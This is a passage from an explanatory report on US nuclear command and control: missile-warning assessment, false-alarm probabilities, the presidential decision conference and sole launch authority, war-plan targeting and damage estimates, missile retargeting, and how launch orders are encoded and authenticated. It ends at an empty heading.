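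The teams can report "no", "medium" or "high" confidence. The official definitions do not appear to be public, but according to Blair, either medium or high confidence is enough to bring in the president. The levels do not correspond to numerical probabilities. They also differ from the confidence that a radar operator reports, which concerns only the data from that radar.

Very few reports get this far. Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated false alarms for the Armed Services Committee, published figures for January 1979 through June 1980. Duty officers held 3,703 routine "missile display conferences", nearly seven a day, and another 147 about detections that might threaten North America. Only four events (five by GAO's count) led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nobody had ever convened the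 next stage, a "missile attack conference" that includes the president. Hayes found no comparable public figures for recent years. He reports that a quiet shift at Buckley typically involves six to 20 missiles, but combatants in recent wars have sometimes fired hundreds in a day.

### Two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology means confirming an attack with two independent kinds of sensor that use different physics. The same natural event is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both an infrared satellite and a radar. Sunlight on a cloud can cause one in the satellite but doesn't produce a radar track. A dead rocket stage can show up on radar but has no burning engine for the satellite to detect. Two satellites do not meet the standard because both rely on infrared. Space Operations Command states that the satellites' reports alone cannot provide unambiguous strategic warning.

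This standard is hard to apply in the time available. In Blair's account, officers would notify the president of an ICBM attack before ground radars had detected anything, and the president would choose a response about 17 minutes after launch. That would leave two to seven minutes to consider the radar data. Air & Space Forces Magazine described the practice in 1985 as taking no significant action until a second source had verified the first, unless a single source gave early and substantial evidence. Officers can therefore raise the alarm on satellite data alone, but they would want radar confirmation before anyone took irreversible action.

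If the second sensor detects nothing, that is also evidence, provided that it could have detected the missile. STRATCOM rated each type of sensor green if it covered at least 75 percent of the threat area, yellow if it covered 25 to 75 percent, and red if it covered less. Even a green rating could leave a quarter of the area uncovered. If a missile came from the south, where radar coverage is thin, the lack of a radar detection would be only weak evidence that the satellite warning was false.

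### How much a second alarm adds

Real false-alarm rates are secret and nobody knows the true chance of an attack, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that an attack has a one-in-a-million chance on any given day. Each type of sensor falsely shows an attack on one day in 1,000 and detects 99 percent of real attacks. If *p* is the chance of an attack before any alarm, *d* the chance of an alarm when there is an attack, and *f* the chance of an alarm when there is none, then the chance that an alarm is real is

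*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For one sensor, the probability that an alarm is real is about 0.1 percent. Over a billion days, or 2.7 million years, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about a million false alarms, so about 999 of every 1,000 alarms from this seemingly excellent sensor would be false.

Suppose that both sensors give an alarm and that their errors are independent. Both would give false alarms on only one day in a million, or 1,000 of the billion days, and both would detect 980 of the real attacks. The chance that the alarm is real therefore rises to about 50 percent. If the second sensor gives no alarm, the chance falls to about one in 100,000.

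The improvement depends almost entirely on the sensors' false alarms being independent. If a fault somewhere in the system makes both sensors appear to show an attack on one day in 10,000, it adds 100,000 false double alarms to the 1,000 that arise by coincidence, and the chance that a double alarm is real drops to about 1 percent. Making each sensor ten times less prone to false alarms would leave that chance at about 1 percent, because the shared fault would still cause nearly all the false double alarms.

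The example treats every alarm alike, but real displays vary. Hundreds of tracks that begin at known missile fields and develop as an attack should are much stronger evidence than a single faint track. Staff use these details to reject errors, but this does not help them when the false data comes from a realistic simulation.

### Faults that both sensors share

On 9 November 1979, someone at NORAD accidentally put simulated attack data into the live computer system. The system automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to the National Security Archive's *False Alarm*, a declassified memorandum to the president. In June 1980, a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment randomly replaced zeros with 2s in the message field for the number of attacking missiles. The sensors had not detected an attack in either case. The errors arose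 later, in equipment that handles both infrared and radar data.

NORAD then built a separate site for testing software. It stopped checking its lines with messages in the format of an attack message, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending to other command posts. Bomber controllers were told to compare NORAD's message, under most conditions, with data directly from the sensors before alerting their crews. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter, reports that the first repair, a software change made after the alarm on 3 June, failed to identify the same error immediately on 6 June.

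### Separate commands for assessment and retaliation

STRATCOM directs the nuclear forces, but NORAD assesses attacks on North America. The June 1980 alarm shows why this division is useful. The forces then belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), STRATCOM's predecessor. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more. Its staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines.

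This was a sensible precaution and easy to reverse, but it also shows how responsibility for forces can affect how a person judges the evidence. An officer who might lose bombers by waiting has a reason to act on weak data. NORAD's commander has no nuclear forces to save and can more easily wait for a second source. Separating the jobs also prevents a commander who wants to launch quickly from deciding whether an attack is under way.

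History probably explains the arrangement as much as design does. SAC began in 1946 as a bomber force. The United States and Canada set up NORAD in 1957 to defend against Soviet bombers, so it was already running a warning network when long-range missiles arrived. A joint command also let Canada take part in warning without taking part in decisions about US nuclear forces.

The separation applies only to retaliation. The same general commands both NORAD and US Northern Command, which is responsible for defending the United States against ballistic missiles, as General Gregory Guillot told the Senate.

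The separation between assessing an attack and recommending a response is less complete than the formal roles suggest. STRATCOM's commander validates warnings about missiles outside North America and, under the 2011 instruction, takes over assessment if another command cannot do it. Blair argues that STRATCOM has become more central to assessing attacks and notifying the president, and that its commander might phone the president directly. The same officer could then tell the president that an attack was real and recommend how to respond. NORAD would still make its own assessment, but the president might hear STRATCOM's first.

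### What political context adds, and how it misleads

Sensors cannot show why someone launched a missile. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) argues that judging whether a launch is a genuine threat requires understanding the political and military situation. An attack would be more plausible if unusual numbers of submarines were leaving port or leaders were moving to shelters, and less plausible if a missile test had been announced beforehand. The size of the supposed attack matters too. A single missile during a calm period would be a strange way to start a nuclear war, because it would leave nearly all US forces able to retaliate.

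In the probability example, this information changes *p*, the chance of an attack estimated before any alarm. Suppose a severe crisis raises it from one in a million to one in 1,000, which is also an invented figure.

| Evidence | Chance of attack if *p* is one in a million | Chance of attack if *p* is one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1 percent | 50 percent |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 50 percent | 99.9 percent |
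| Two alarms, with the shared fault | 1 percent | 91 percent |

If the crisis really has made an attack that much more likely, officers should take the same alarm far more seriously. But if they have misread the crisis, the same sensor data could leave them 91 percent sure of an attack when the evidence justified 1 percent.

In 1979 the Soviet Union created VRYAN, a computer program that estimated the risk of a US first strike from military, political and economic indicators, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. Such indicators are ambiguous because a country that fears an attack may disperse its forces and raise their alert level, as would a country preparing one. Each side can therefore mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

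A crisis can also make false reports more common. In peacetime, operators who send out warnings of short-range missiles must take two actions to release a message, which guards against accidental release. Under the 2011 instruction, site commanders could drop the second action in a crisis or war. This saves time but removes a check when recipients are most ready to believe the message.

Context can also make a real attack look like a false alarm. A government planning a surprise attack would try to keep relations calm and hide its preparations, so the absence of a crisis is weakest as evidence against this kind of attack, which the warning system exists to detect.

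## The conference at which the president decides

If these checks don't rule out a reported attack, officers connect the president to a secure call. Chambers and colleagues found that staff had identified every past false missile warning as false before it led to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Public accounts of the call are therefore based on written procedures, exercises and the recollections of former officials, and differ on some details.

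### How the call reaches the president

The first people on the line are duty officers and advisers, who try to confirm what the sensors have detected. As the threat looks more real, they add more senior people and eventually the president. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, described this sequence in an interview for *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study of launch authority that draws on interviews with former officials. Any senior participant can convene a conference. In a massive surprise attack, the officer in charge of the Pentagon's National Military Command Center or STRATCOM's commander would probably bring in the president immediately.

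Accounts differ on the final step. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear policy official on the Joint Staff, says the Pentagon center contacts the White House Military Office, which puts the president on a secure channel. Blair writes that the center may first ask the secretary of defense for approval, and that STRATCOM might start the conference before the center does. Both accounts could be true, since a commander who knows the president well might not wait for the formal procedure.

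The purpose of the call changes as it goes on. In an emergency conference, participants work out what is happening and what to do about it. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the officer in charge of the Pentagon center opens a nuclear decision conference, which can produce an order. Hays instead describes threat and missile attack conferences followed by a final execution conference, in which staff oversee the sending of orders. He adds that each conference follows a script so that participants get the essential information quickly and decisions are recorded accurately. According to Chambers and colleagues, officials have rewritten the scripts in recent years to sound more like a conversation and less like an interrogation.

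STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the possible responses and their consequences, and recommends one. NORAD's commander may describe the threat. Blair expects the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or the vice chairman to join, with about ten others, including the secretaries of defense and state, the national security adviser and regional military commanders. Some have failed to join the call in time during exercises and real events. Those who join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

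A president in a hurry might therefore hear only one recommendation, from an officer whose command exists to carry out nuclear strikes. The other advisers could offer a wider view, but most have had little practice. Chambers and colleagues found that military crews rehearse their part routinely, while senior officials with broad duties have paid little attention to theirs since the Cold War.

### What sole authority means

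The president does not need anyone's agreement to order a nuclear strike, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. The usual legal basis is the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. The policy dates from 1948, when the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, a paper that left the decision to the president.

The practice is slightly older. The July 1945 directive to drop atomic bombs on Japan cited the approval of the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff, and ordered the Air Force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. President Truman took control of any further use that August, and Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that he did so to limit his generals. Critics now regard sole authority mainly as a lack of restraint on the president.

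Hays writes at one point that the president and the secretary of defense together hold legal authority over nuclear use. This conflicts with the other accounts and with his own description of the president as the sole authority. The Department of Defense requires the president's explicit authorization and lists the secretary among the advisers.

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs has no command role. General Mark Milley, then the chairman, told Congress in 2021 that he was part of the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. In a decision conference, he would help authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed".

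The president's sole authority also includes the power to cancel an order, as the Carnegie Endowment (2019) notes. For missiles, a president could use that power only in the few minutes before launch.

### Which orders an officer must refuse

US officers must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Under the law of armed conflict, a strike must serve a military purpose (necessity), be aimed at military targets, not civilians (distinction), and avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain (proportionality). A strike on a country that posed no threat would fail these tests. But a lawful strike could kill a great many people. Weaver told Knight-Boyle that an option expected to kill seven million Russian civilians could be proportionate if planners could show it would save 170 million Americans.

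Military lawyers review the prepared options in advance, but they cannot know the circumstances in which a president will choose one. In practice, only the officers at the command center and STRATCOM's commander could judge whether an order is lawful in those circumstances. Missile crews receive a short coded message with no explanation and presume that an order from the proper authority is legal. An officer who refuses an order also takes a risk, because a court would decide only afterward whether it was lawful, and the maximum penalty for disobeying a lawful order in wartime is death.

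The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Kehler similarly says that if an order had made no sense to him, he would have told the president he needed more information.

Officials have occasionally tried to add a check. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried by President Nixon's behavior, told officers to consult him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger about any nuclear order. Milley made a similar request at the end of President Trump's first term, asking officers to call him. Knight-Boyle points out that subordinates would not have been obliged to follow either request, and that Schlesinger or Milley might have been unable to stop the order.

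### The briefcase and the card

A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase of about 40 pounds, called the "football", which holds a book of strike options and communications equipment. The president also has a plastic card, the "biscuit", printed with a code that the National Security Agency produces. An officer at the Pentagon center asks the president to prove his or her identity with this code. The code only confirms who is speaking, and officers send separate codes with the launch order to unlock and fire the weapons.

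Presidents have not always kept the card safe. After the 1981 attempt on Ronald Reagan's life, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card inside, and the FBI recovered it from the trash. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months. The Clinton story is hard to reconcile with reports that the agency generates a new code every day, so one of the accounts is probably incomplete. A lost card mainly weakens positive control, because the president may be unable to authenticate an order. A stranger who found it would still have to reach the command center and convince the officers there.

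### How many minutes are left

If the president wants to launch ICBMs before an attack destroys them, the conference call has a deadline. The table uses Blair's estimates for a Russian attack in which the first warheads land after 27 minutes and the rest by about 30 minutes. The faster case uses Knight-Boyle's shorter figures for sending the order and preparing the missiles, and assumes that staff reach the president within a minute.

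| Step | Blair's estimate (minutes) | Faster case (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the launch and make a first assessment | 4 | 4 |
| Reach the president and advisers | 5 | 1 |
| Brief the president | 1 | 1 |
| Authenticate the president, write and send the order | 3 | 1 |
| Crews check the order and prepare the missiles | 2 | 2 |
| Fire all the selected ICBMs | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **20** | **14** |
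| Left for deliberation, first impact at 27 minutes | 7 | 13 |
| Left for deliberation, first impact at 15 minutes | None (5 too few) | 1 |

Blair's figure of seven minutes fits the common estimate, repeated by the Congressional Research Service, that a president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Much of the difference between the columns comes from the time needed to find the president and connect the call, which could depend on whether the president was at a desk, asleep or in a motorcade.

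The briefing is also very short. Blair allows one minute for the threat, the options and their consequences, by which he mainly means civilian deaths in Russia. Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to "a blip on a radar scope". According to the Department of Defense, a president in a crisis will hear how likely nuclear weapons are to achieve the country's aims and what the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications are, and may consult allies. That description suits a crisis lasting days.

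A missile launched from a submarine near the coast would take about half as long to arrive as an ICBM, according to the Congressional Research Service. If such missiles hit the silos after 15 minutes, the president would have at most a minute to think, and by Blair's estimates the order would come too late.

If the submarine's missiles are aimed at Washington and the silos are safe for longer, staff would only have to get the order out of the capital before impact. The first four steps take 13 minutes by Blair's estimates and seven in the faster case, leaving two to eight minutes. If the president died first, the decision would pass to a successor.

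Submarines at sea do not face these deadlines. In Blair's timeline, US submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when Russian warheads have already landed.

The schedule is also tightest for an attack during a calm period. Hays imagines a first strike that follows months of cyberattacks and a collapse of diplomacy in Europe, with Russia already dispersing its mobile missiles. Staff are preparing to advise the president before any launch, so assembling the call would take less time. Weaver adds that in such a crisis the United States would have sent more submarines to sea and put bombers on alert. Losing the ICBMs would then matter less, and the president would have less reason to hurry. But an adversary might misread these precautions.

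The procedure does not require the president to choose a strike. Chambers and colleagues object to diagrams that run in a straight line from warning to launch, because participants can keep returning to the evidence and the president can wait. They also point out that a president who lacks the time to become confident could mistakenly hold back from a strike that would have prevented further attacks.

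Some reformers want the president to "decide under attack", choosing during the call to retaliate but ordering the military to wait until a set time. This would get a decision out before the president lost contact and leave time to discover a false alarm, but it would not save the ICBMs. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt the idea because of its effects on deterrence and allies' confidence.

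### When no missile is on its way

The president has the same authority to use nuclear weapons first. The United States has never promised not to, and the Congressional Research Service finds no legal barrier apart from the law of armed conflict. The order would go through the same command center with the same identity check, but the president would usually have no deadline.

Advisers then have far more influence. Peter Feaver told PBS that such a decision could take weeks or months, giving them many chances to shape it. They could work through the ordinary committees of the National Security Council. If a president called the Pentagon center without warning and asked for a strike, Kehler would expect the officer on duty to ask why and to bring in senior officials. He considers it implausible, though theoretically possible, that officers would simply comply with an illegal order.

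A president who behaves erratically is harder to stop during a real war, as Weaver acknowledges. It is easier to argue that a strike is lawful when there is an enemy and a military purpose, so officers who would question an order in peacetime would have much less reason to question one during a war.

The war with Iran has made this a current dispute. *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, May 2026) argued that the war had increased the risk of an unwise nuclear order. *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported that by November more than 200 organizations were asking Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran.

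### Whether a second official should have to agree

In a 2023 poll, 61 percent of Americans said they were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Former Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz and former Senator Sam Nunn have criticized combining sole authority with forces that require a decision within minutes (Moniz and Nunn, in *The President and Nuclear Weapons*). The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* accepts that the procedure allows enough time in theory, but argues that its concentration of authority and emphasis on speed could let a president force a decision through.

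Defenders of sole authority reply that requiring a second official's approval could prevent any response. That official might be dead, out of reach or opposed. If each of two people had an independent 90 percent chance of being reachable after an attack, the chance of reaching both would be 81 percent. An enemy could also block retaliation by killing either one. Naming alternates would reduce this problem, but staff would have to establish, while missiles were in flight, who was entitled to act.

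Most reformers avoid this objection by exempting retaliation from their proposals. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the secretary of defense certify that an order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except during an enemy attack. A House bill, the Nuclear First-Strike Security Act, would require the defense secretary to certify both. Another bill would require Congress to approve a first strike, and a third would only require the secretary to notify Congress before carrying out an order when there is no declaration of war.

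The main argument for certification is that the duty to stop an unlawful order now falls on military officers, who risk prosecution if they are wrong. Betts and Waxman consider disobedience without clear legal backing an unreliable safeguard. A formal rule would give a civilian official the right to withhold consent.

Knight-Boyle doubts that the official would use it, because the president appoints the secretary and the attorney general and would presumably choose people unlikely to refuse. She also sees a constitutional and democratic problem in giving unelected officials an effective veto over the commander-in-chief. Even a loyal appointee might balk at personally certifying a plainly illegal strike, which weakens the first objection. The constitutional objection is harder to answer, especially in a war that Congress has already authorized.

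Any such rule also needs a workable line between first use and response. Feaver gives the example of a president who learns that another country is about to fire a missile at Los Angeles. Striking that missile with a nuclear weapon would be first use, since nothing has yet been launched, but the president might have only thirty minutes to decide. If the exception for enemy attack covered this case, a president could invoke it based on disputed intelligence. If it did not, the second official would have to be available, informed and willing to sign within those thirty minutes.

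## War plans and the preparation of options

A president can order a large strike within minutes only because planners have already worked out which weapons would hit which targets, and when. STRATCOM's staff in Nebraska do most of this work, and their plan contains the options that officers would present in a decision conference.

### From presidential guidance to a plan

The president issues written guidance on the purposes of nuclear weapons and what the forces must be able to do. The secretary of defense adds more detailed policy, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turns it into instructions for the military commands. U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM) then writes the operational plan. The partly declassified *USSTRATCOM OPLAN 8010-12 Strategic Deterrence and Force Employment* (2012) met a requirement set by the chairman. Staff coordinated it with eight other commands, and it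 needed the defense secretary's approval to replace the previous plan.

The president's guidance gets longer as it passes down to the planners. Admiral James Ellis, a former STRATCOM commander, recalled that the president's direction to him was less than two pages long and the Joint Staff's explanation of it was 26. Kristensen (2010) argues in *Obama and the Nuclear War Plan* that these additions can change the plan in ways a president might not notice. A two-page directive needs interpretation, and the secretary's approval is a chance to catch mistakes. But according to the Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001), very few people in the White House or Congress had ever read the war plan, and even fewer understood how planners derived it from the guidance.

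### Targets and aim points

STRATCOM and the regional commands nominate and vet targets, such as missile silos, submarine bases, command centers and arms factories. Engineers then model how each structure would respond to explosions of different sizes, and the Defense Intelligence Agency records the result as a vulnerability number. Planners use this number to choose an aim point, which they call the "desired ground zero". One weapon can cover several targets if they are close together. Planners can move the aim point off center to spare people nearby, or raise the height of the explosion to reduce fallout.

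The list of potential targets shrank from about 16,000 in 1985 to 2,500 in 1995, then grew to 3,000 some years later, according to Citizendium's *Single Integrated Operational Plan*. This is an online encyclopedia article, and so a weak source for secret figures.

### Estimating the damage

For each pairing of weapon and target, planners calculate the damage expectancy, which is the chance that the weapon will arrive, explode and do at least the required damage. The Department of Defense publishes the formulas:

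probability of arrival = weapon reliability × prelaunch survivability × probability of penetrating defenses

damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

The last term depends partly on accuracy. Planners measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle within which half the weapons should fall. A common simplification treats a target as destroyed if the weapon explodes within some distance *R* and as unharmed otherwise. The probability of damage is then

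1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²).

If *R* is twice the CEP, this comes to about 94 percent. Halving the CEP has the same effect as doubling *R*, but doubling *R* takes about eight times the yield, because the radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of yield. More accurate missiles therefore let planners use much smaller warheads.

Suppose a missile is 90 percent reliable, has a 95 percent chance of surviving until launch and a 98 percent chance of getting past defenses. Its damage expectancy is then 79 percent. A second identical missile raises the figure to 95 percent if the two fail independently, but they may not, since missiles of one type can share a defect. Planners can guard against this by "cross-targeting", or assigning different kinds of weapon, such as an ICBM and a submarine missile, to one target.

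Prelaunch survivability depends heavily on when the president gives the order. If the United States waited out an attack before launching and only one silo in ten survived, the damage expectancy for a single ICBM would fall from 79 percent to about 8 percent. An option that relies on ICBMs could therefore lose most of its effectiveness once the incoming warheads land.

Estimates of reliability and accuracy come from operational tests that the Air Force and Navy run under rules Hayes describes. But nobody has fired hundreds of nuclear missiles at once, so the estimates for a large attack are extrapolated from much smaller tests.

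### Why the work went to computers

Planners also have to stop their own weapons from destroying each other. The blast, radiation and debris from one explosion can wreck a warhead that arrives nearby soon afterward, and a bomber must not fly through an area that missiles are about to hit.

This example has three missiles and three targets: an airfield and two bunkers close together. The numbers are invented. The percentages are damage expectancies, and each missile launches as soon as its crew can fire it.

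| Missile | Arrives after | Airfield | Bunker 1 | Bunker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine missile | 15 minutes | 90% | 85% | 60% |
| ICBM A | 28 minutes | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| ICBM B | 30 minutes | 85% | 65% | 45% |

There are six ways to assign one missile to each target. A planner who starts with the best single pairing sends the submarine missile to the airfield, which leaves ICBM A for bunker 2 and ICBM B for bunker 1. This destroys 2.25 targets on average. Sending the submarine missile to bunker 1 and ICBM B to the airfield instead raises the average to 2.40.

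The plan must also meet two timing limits. A missile must hit the airfield within 29 minutes, before the last aircraft leave, and the explosions at the bunkers must be at least ten minutes apart. The 2.40 plan fails because ICBM B reaches the airfield a minute late. The 2.25 plan fails because the two ICBMs reach the bunkers only two minutes apart. The best plan that meets both limits sends the submarine missile to bunker 1, ICBM A to the airfield and ICBM B to bunker 2, for an average of 2.10.

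A planner could make the 2.25 plan workable by launching ICBM B eight minutes later, but the missile would spend those eight minutes in a silo that may be under attack. If its chance of surviving the wait is below about 77 percent, the 2.10 plan is still better.

Planners can easily assign three missiles by hand. Ten missiles and ten targets allow 3.6 million assignments, and with 20 of each, a computer checking a billion assignments per second would need 77 years to try them all. In 1955 Harold Kuhn published a method that finds the best one-to-one assignment without checking every possibility. It does not cover timing limits or the use of several weapons against one target, and no known method solves every large problem of that kind quickly. Planners therefore need software that finds good assignments, even if it cannot prove that they are the best. The software also needs to check each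 change for conflicts, since moving one weapon can affect many others.

### From one attack to a set of options

The Air Force and the Navy planned separately until the Navy began deploying missile submarines. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two services then set up a Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff to combine their plans. The staff worked at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which already had planners and computers. In December 1960 it completed the first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which took effect the next year. Weapons and Warfare's *The US Strategy for Nuclear War* (2017) describes the plan as one massive attack with no alternatives.

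The Kennedy administration replaced the earlier war plan with SIOP-63, which divided the targets into five categories, from missile sites to urban and industrial areas. A president could in principle attack the Soviet Union's forces while holding back from its cities. In 1974 President Nixon asked for smaller options as well. Under President Clinton the plan had four major attack options and 65 limited ones, according to Citizendium.

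Planning for countries other than Russia and China developed later. In the 1990s, STRATCOM could put together such strikes quickly but had none ready to give to crews. In 2003 it added executable options against regional states, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *White House Guidance Led to New Nuclear Strike Plans Against Proliferators*. The SIOP was renamed Operations Plan (OPLAN) 8044 that year and later became OPLAN 8010. Kristensen describes the 2009 version as a "family of plans" against six potential adversaries, which he believed were Russia, China, North Korea, Iran, Syria and a terrorist group working with a state.

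The kinds of target changed much less. In both 1976 and 2009, planners had to cover military forces, weapons of mass destruction, leadership and the industries that support a war. Kristensen argues that successive presidents cut the number of warheads while asking for more options against more countries, which made the plan more complicated than its Cold War predecessor.

The cuts may now be ending. The treaty that limited US and Russian deployed warheads expired in February 2026, and the Congressional Research Service reports a debate over adding warheads to existing missiles. Planners also have to consider Russia and China together, so they may not be able to rely on the same weapons for both.

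### Prepared and adaptive options

For a prepared option, planners assign the weapons, fix the timing and distribute the instructions in advance, so an order only has to specify the option and the start time. Sending that order and readying the missiles takes about five minutes in Blair's timeline, but preparing the option takes far longer. According to Citizendium, the process from guidance to finished plan takes up to 18 months, and Kristensen reported in 2010 that changing a large option took months.

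In adaptive planning, staff build or change an option during a crisis. Kristensen wrote that they could do this within a few hours for an option with a few warheads. The calculations for so few weapons are short, so most of that time probably goes to finding the target, choosing aim points, checking for conflicts and getting instructions to the crews. Staff save time by drawing targets from the prepared plans. They must also consider which countries the missiles would fly over. An ICBM fired from the United States at North Korea would pass over Russia, which is a reason to use a submarine or a bomber instead.

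Adaptive planning takes a few hours, which is much too long if missiles are already on their way, so a president who wanted to launch under attack would have to choose a prepared option. But a prepared option can be out of date if mobile missile launchers have left their bases, and a limited war may call for a strike that nobody foresaw. STRATCOM originally developed adaptive planning largely to deal with mobile missiles.

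The distinction is also less sharp than the names suggest. Kristensen says the plans appear to have four levels of completeness, and only those at Level 4 are ready to carry out; staff would have to finish the others first. In 2010, many of the warheads for the largest plans were in storage, so those plans could not have been carried out in full until crews loaded them.

Lawyers have to review both kinds of option. As of 2012, U.S. Strategic Command required one legal review when planners developed a strike option and another before anyone carried it out. For an adaptive option, both reviews have to fit into the hours available. During an attack, the second review could last only as long as the decision conference.

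### The planning computers

Much of the public information about the planning computers comes from contracts and budgets. In the 1990s STRATCOM used the Strategic War Planning System, which had separate parts for aircraft, missiles, targeting, weapon allocation and analysis, according to U.S. Strategic Command's *Statement of Work System Engineering and Program Management Support* (1998). STRATCOM was then four years into a ten-year modernization meant to produce a "living SIOP", a plan staff could update continually instead of rebuilding. One 1998 contract was worth $147 million (Nextgov's *DOD enhances nuke planning* (1998)).

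By 2004 the system had become the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network, which handled both deliberate and adaptive planning (U.S. Air Force's *Strat War Planning Sys* (2004)). The U.S. Air Force's *Missile Applications Software Support II (MASS II)* (2011), a contract notice, gives the clearest public description of the software that assigns weapons. A program called DARTS first allocated ICBMs and submarine missiles, then assigned them to targets. It also analyzed the effects of missile and aircraft weapons and adjusted their missions to fit together, a step called "timing and deconfliction". Another program planned routes for bombers, cruise missiles and tankers (Washington Technology's *BAE to support U.S. Strategic Command* (2008)).

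AFCEA's *Collaboration Enables Strategic Missions*, an article from a defense trade association, describes a larger role for the software. It reports that when a threat arises, the network generates several courses of action with estimates of success, collateral damage, resources and time, and commanders choose among them. The article may exaggerate how much is automated. The Air Force's notice included on-site support for STRATCOM's "missile strike planners", which suggests that software proposes assignments and staff check and change them.

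The Air Force is now merging this network and four related programs into the Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System. HigherGov's *Strategic Mission Planning & Execution System (SMPES)*, a commercial summary of budget documents, lists development funding of $62.8 million in fiscal 2024 and a request of $75.2 million for 2026. The merged system will combine weapon planning with information on which missiles, aircraft and submarines are ready and likely to survive. Part of it will run at mobile sites, so planners could keep working if they lost their headquarters. The division of labor has changed little since 1998. A notice to contractors from the U.S. Air Force (2024) still listed separate applications for missiles, aircraft, and targets and aim points. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to play a smaller part in targeting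 than in warning and decision support.

### Giving a missile a new target

A new option can't be carried out until the weapons have the right targeting data. An ICBM's guidance computer stores a set of numbers for each target, which planners calculate from the positions of the silo and the target, the path between them and the height at which the warhead should explode. During powered flight, instruments measure the missile's acceleration. The computer uses these measurements to calculate the missile's speed and position, steers it toward the required path and ends the thrust when its velocity will carry the warhead to the target. Retargeting means replacing the stored numbers or selecting a different set before launch, since nobody can change them afterward.

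In the 1960s, a maintenance team had to take new targeting data to a missile's silo. In the 1970s, the Air Force installed the Command Data Buffer, which let crews in underground control centers send the data to their Minuteman III missiles by cable. This cut the time needed to retarget a missile from most of a day to roughly half an hour, and new consoles in the 1990s shortened it further. A missile can also store several targets, and switching to one of them is faster than loading a new one. The United States keeps its ICBMs aimed at the open ocean from day to day, so crews would have to select a wartime target before a real launch.

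A submarine moves, so planners ashore cannot calculate its missiles' exact paths in advance. They supply the target data, and a fire-control computer on board calculates each path from the submarine's current position. Bomber crews can receive a new target in flight, but if they carry cruise missiles, they need a route for each missile and must load it into the missile before release.

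## How a launch order is written, checked and carried out

Once the president chooses a strike option, officers turn the spoken decision into a coded message. Crews must check that the message is genuine before they carry out the order.

### From a spoken order to a coded message

The president would normally give the order to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Others might receive it first, including the secretary of defense, STRATCOM's commander and the general or admiral aboard an airborne E-6B (Harvey, *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, 2019). Whoever takes the call must confirm that the speaker is the president, normally using the code on the "biscuit".

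According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the secretary of defense might confirm that the order came from the president, but an officer at the Pentagon center could do this instead. Confirming the source of the order would not mean approving it.

A small team at the center then writes an Emergency Action Message (EAM), the coded message that carries a nuclear order to the forces. It contains the chosen option, the launch time, codes that unlock the weapons, and codes that show the message is genuine. Knight-Boyle puts it at about 150 characters. It can be this short because the crews already have the plans. A short message is easier to repeat and to send over the slow radio links that reach submarines.

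The center sends the EAM directly to missile crews, submarines, bombers and the rest of the nuclear chain of command, using several links at once in case some fail. STRATCOM's main job at this point is to retransmit it. If an attack has disabled the Pentagon center, Blair expects STRATCOM's headquarters to write the message too, since its staff are always on high alert and well practiced.

### Valid, authentic and lawful orders

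A crew that receives an emergency action message (EAM) first checks that it is valid, meaning that it has the correct form. If part of the message is missing or garbled, the crew has to wait for a complete copy. The crew then checks that the message is authentic, meaning that its codes match codes the crew already holds. An order is lawful if the strike complies with the law of armed conflict. Neither check tests this, so an unlawful order could pass both.

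Official usage is looser. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) uses "valid nuclear control order" for an order that a unit may act on, so "valid" there presumably covers both form and codes.

For the second check, crews use sealed authenticators, cards that the military distributes in advance and crews keep in locked safes. Hays notes that the codes are time-sensitive. The officers open the card and compare its code with the one in the message. A match is strong evidence that the message came from a command center authorized to send it. It does not directly show that the president gave the order, so the crews rely on the center to have checked the president's identity properly. The people who control access to the cards must pass the same reliability screening as those who handle weapons.

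The sender can also make mistakes. Blair writes that he knows of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one, but he gives no date and does not say how the crews reacted. Checking only the order's format might not expose such an error, because a practice order may be correctly formatted. Authentication against the sealed cards is the better safeguard, provided that practice messages never carry matching codes.

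### The two-person rule

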